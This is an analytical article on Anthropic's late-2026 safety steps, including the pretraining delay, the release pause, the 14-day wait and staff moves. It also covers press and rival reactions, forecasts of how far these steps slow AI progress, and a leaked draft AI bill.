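Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while other research continued. It wanted to reach a higher standard of alignment and security first, particularly in protecting the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its progress by January was not good enough. The delay may overlap with another of more than a month, also meant to prevent theft, that Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus.

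Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The release pause probably began after Fable 5.2 went on sale, since Amodei described the pause as recent.

Anthropic adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends. He said Anthropic's wait might get longer.

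Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that train and run its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date set for their return. Nolan reported that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, many of them found by its models. These steps partly fulfil the "broader push" that Amodei had promised in September.

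### How the press and rivals responded

Reuters had left Amodei's call and the share sale out of its story on METR's finding, but it covered all three in a later story, which The Straits Times published as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Reuters took the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of the pressure AI companies face from investors and competitors. AP's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also covered METR's estimate and the record listing, and explained that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks.

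Some reports confused the training delay with the release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the public and that this gave researchers six more weeks. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain, while the release pause covers models it has already built and ends when the classifiers are good enough. CNN's Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the release pause, so readers of different outlets could get different ideas of what Anthropic had stopped.

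In September, several rivals endorsed Amodei's call within hours. Parekh thought that in November Amodei became the first head of a leading AI company to propose a government speed limit on recursive self-improvement, so this time rivals had more to commit to than a general wish to slow down.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), wrote that safety problems had delayed OpenAI that autumn by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up. If he is right, the pause hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than Amodei suggested when he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

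### Why six weeks may be worth only days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, was much less impressed by the six-week training delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's model, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher.

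Lifland's explanation is that Anthropic is delaying a pretraining run "while not stopping R&D". Pretraining turns the company's ideas and computing power into a new model. If researchers keep finding better methods until January, they can use them in the delayed run, so most of the progress is not lost. Anthropic does lose six weeks of help from the new model.

As a simple invented example, suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. In the 42 days of the delay, researchers would do work that would have taken 42 / 1.06, or 39.6 days, with the new model, so they would lose about 2.4 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, they would lose 21 days. The AI Futures Project's model is much more elaborate, but this example shows why its result depends so heavily on how much each new model helps.

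The 14-day wait has a larger effect in these forecasts because it would apply repeatedly. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout "takeoff", the period in which AI takes over AI research and then most other work, it would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, on the generous assumption that it covers every small improvement to a model.

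Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland, they reason that research would continue during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimate uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it is not independent of Lifland's. A 37-day delay is far shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

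Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said the offer of 14 days nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a better number than 50 for the slower speed. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because the older model keeps working.

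Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days measures only the delay in when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well Anthropic aligns the model or protects its weights when training it. Better security could matter a great deal, because a less careful developer that stole the weights would catch up at once. The figure also counts only the training delay, and moving more than 100 people away from building models might slow Anthropic more than that delay does.

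The estimate also leaves out the example Anthropic sets for rivals, which is central to Amodei's case. He tells recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies then take more interest in the practice. This could well work for a waiting period, and Lifland himself sees value in Anthropic practising one. But if OpenAI and Google copied the six-week delay while continuing their research, they too would lose only days. The example matters much more if it leads to longer waits or to a law.

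Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI R&D, which would restrict the research that continues while pretraining is on hold. Amodei is open to such caps but says he is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because companies would then have a reason to develop better ones. They differ because they disagree about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this will take many years, far more than the US lead over China allows. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

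Another reader of the LessWrong post, who writes as Archimedes, asked whether the delay was real. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Others replied that Anthropic would lose its credibility for a small gain if it faked a pause, and that an employee would probably expose it. METR's embedded team could find out by checking whether Anthropic had been ready to start in November.

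### The draft bill

The other steps in Amodei's September plan depend on governments, so Anthropic's part in them is largely lobbying. The company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It was also trying to shape a law.

On 16 October, the day after Anthropic announced METR's access, Politico published a confidential AI bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the parts they disliked. Anthropic replied that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording. Six weeks later, Amodei took a stronger position on each of the disputed points.

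| Issue | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators that need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| When the government can block a model | Only if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | When the model presents an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Federal law overrides some of them | States can go further than federal law in most areas |

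Anthropic may have listened to its critics. The politics had also changed, because the Democrats won the House in November, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said that regulating AI would be a top priority. A company gives up less by asking for a strict law when one is likely anyway. What Anthropic puts in the revised text of the bill will be a better test of its position than the essay.

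One possible defence of the October draft is that a modest bill can pass quickly. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Somebody who believes that might well prefer a modest bill. But this does not explain why the draft would have overridden state laws. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states have led the way in regulating AI in the US so far.

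The November proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants rules to hold back smaller rivals. Amodei also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, but he rejected the view that liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, strongly agreed with him on liability and on state laws in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The theory still has some support, because Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would hamper the Chinese developers whose cheap open models compete with Claude.

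### What the steps cost

Amodei called the delays to release and internal use "costly". The release pause is probably the most expensive step for now, because Anthropic has built models that it could be selling more widely, but the cost is limited because customers had received Fable 5.2 only weeks before. The training delay will cost more later, when the next model reaches customers after its original date.

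The staff moves are also a real sacrifice. A hundred people are only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but they come from the teams that build its models. The 14-day wait requires no sacrifice until Anthropic finishes training another model that advances the frontier, and lobbying for a law required almost none.

| Step | How Anthropic's defenders can read it | How its critics can read it |
|---|---|---|
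| Access for METR | Amodei kept his promise and gave up the veto | Anthropic can redact findings and end the access |
| Release pause | The company is giving up sales for safety | It had already launched its new models before the share sale |
| Training delay | Six weeks is a lot in a close race | It delays dangerous capabilities by days |
| 14-day wait | It is a first trial of a speed limit | It is far shorter than the wait Amodei recommends |
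| Staff moves | Senior people are leaving capabilities work | Capabilities research continues |
| Proposals for a law | Anthropic is asking for limits on itself | Its private draft was weaker than its public position |

Investors did not treat the steps as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, at $106.45, according to Ortutay. That is a gain of roughly $260 billion at the valuation implied by the offer price. The rumours about encryption make the rise hard to interpret, but some buyers may have liked the delay itself, perhaps because it made a damaging accident or a harsh law seem less likely.

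Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to do it in ways outsiders cannot see. The release pause could have been forced, because Anthropic's own safety rules may have left it little choice if the classifiers were as far below standard as Amodei suggests. The training delay looks more voluntary, since Amodei says no incident caused it and no rival had agreed to match it.
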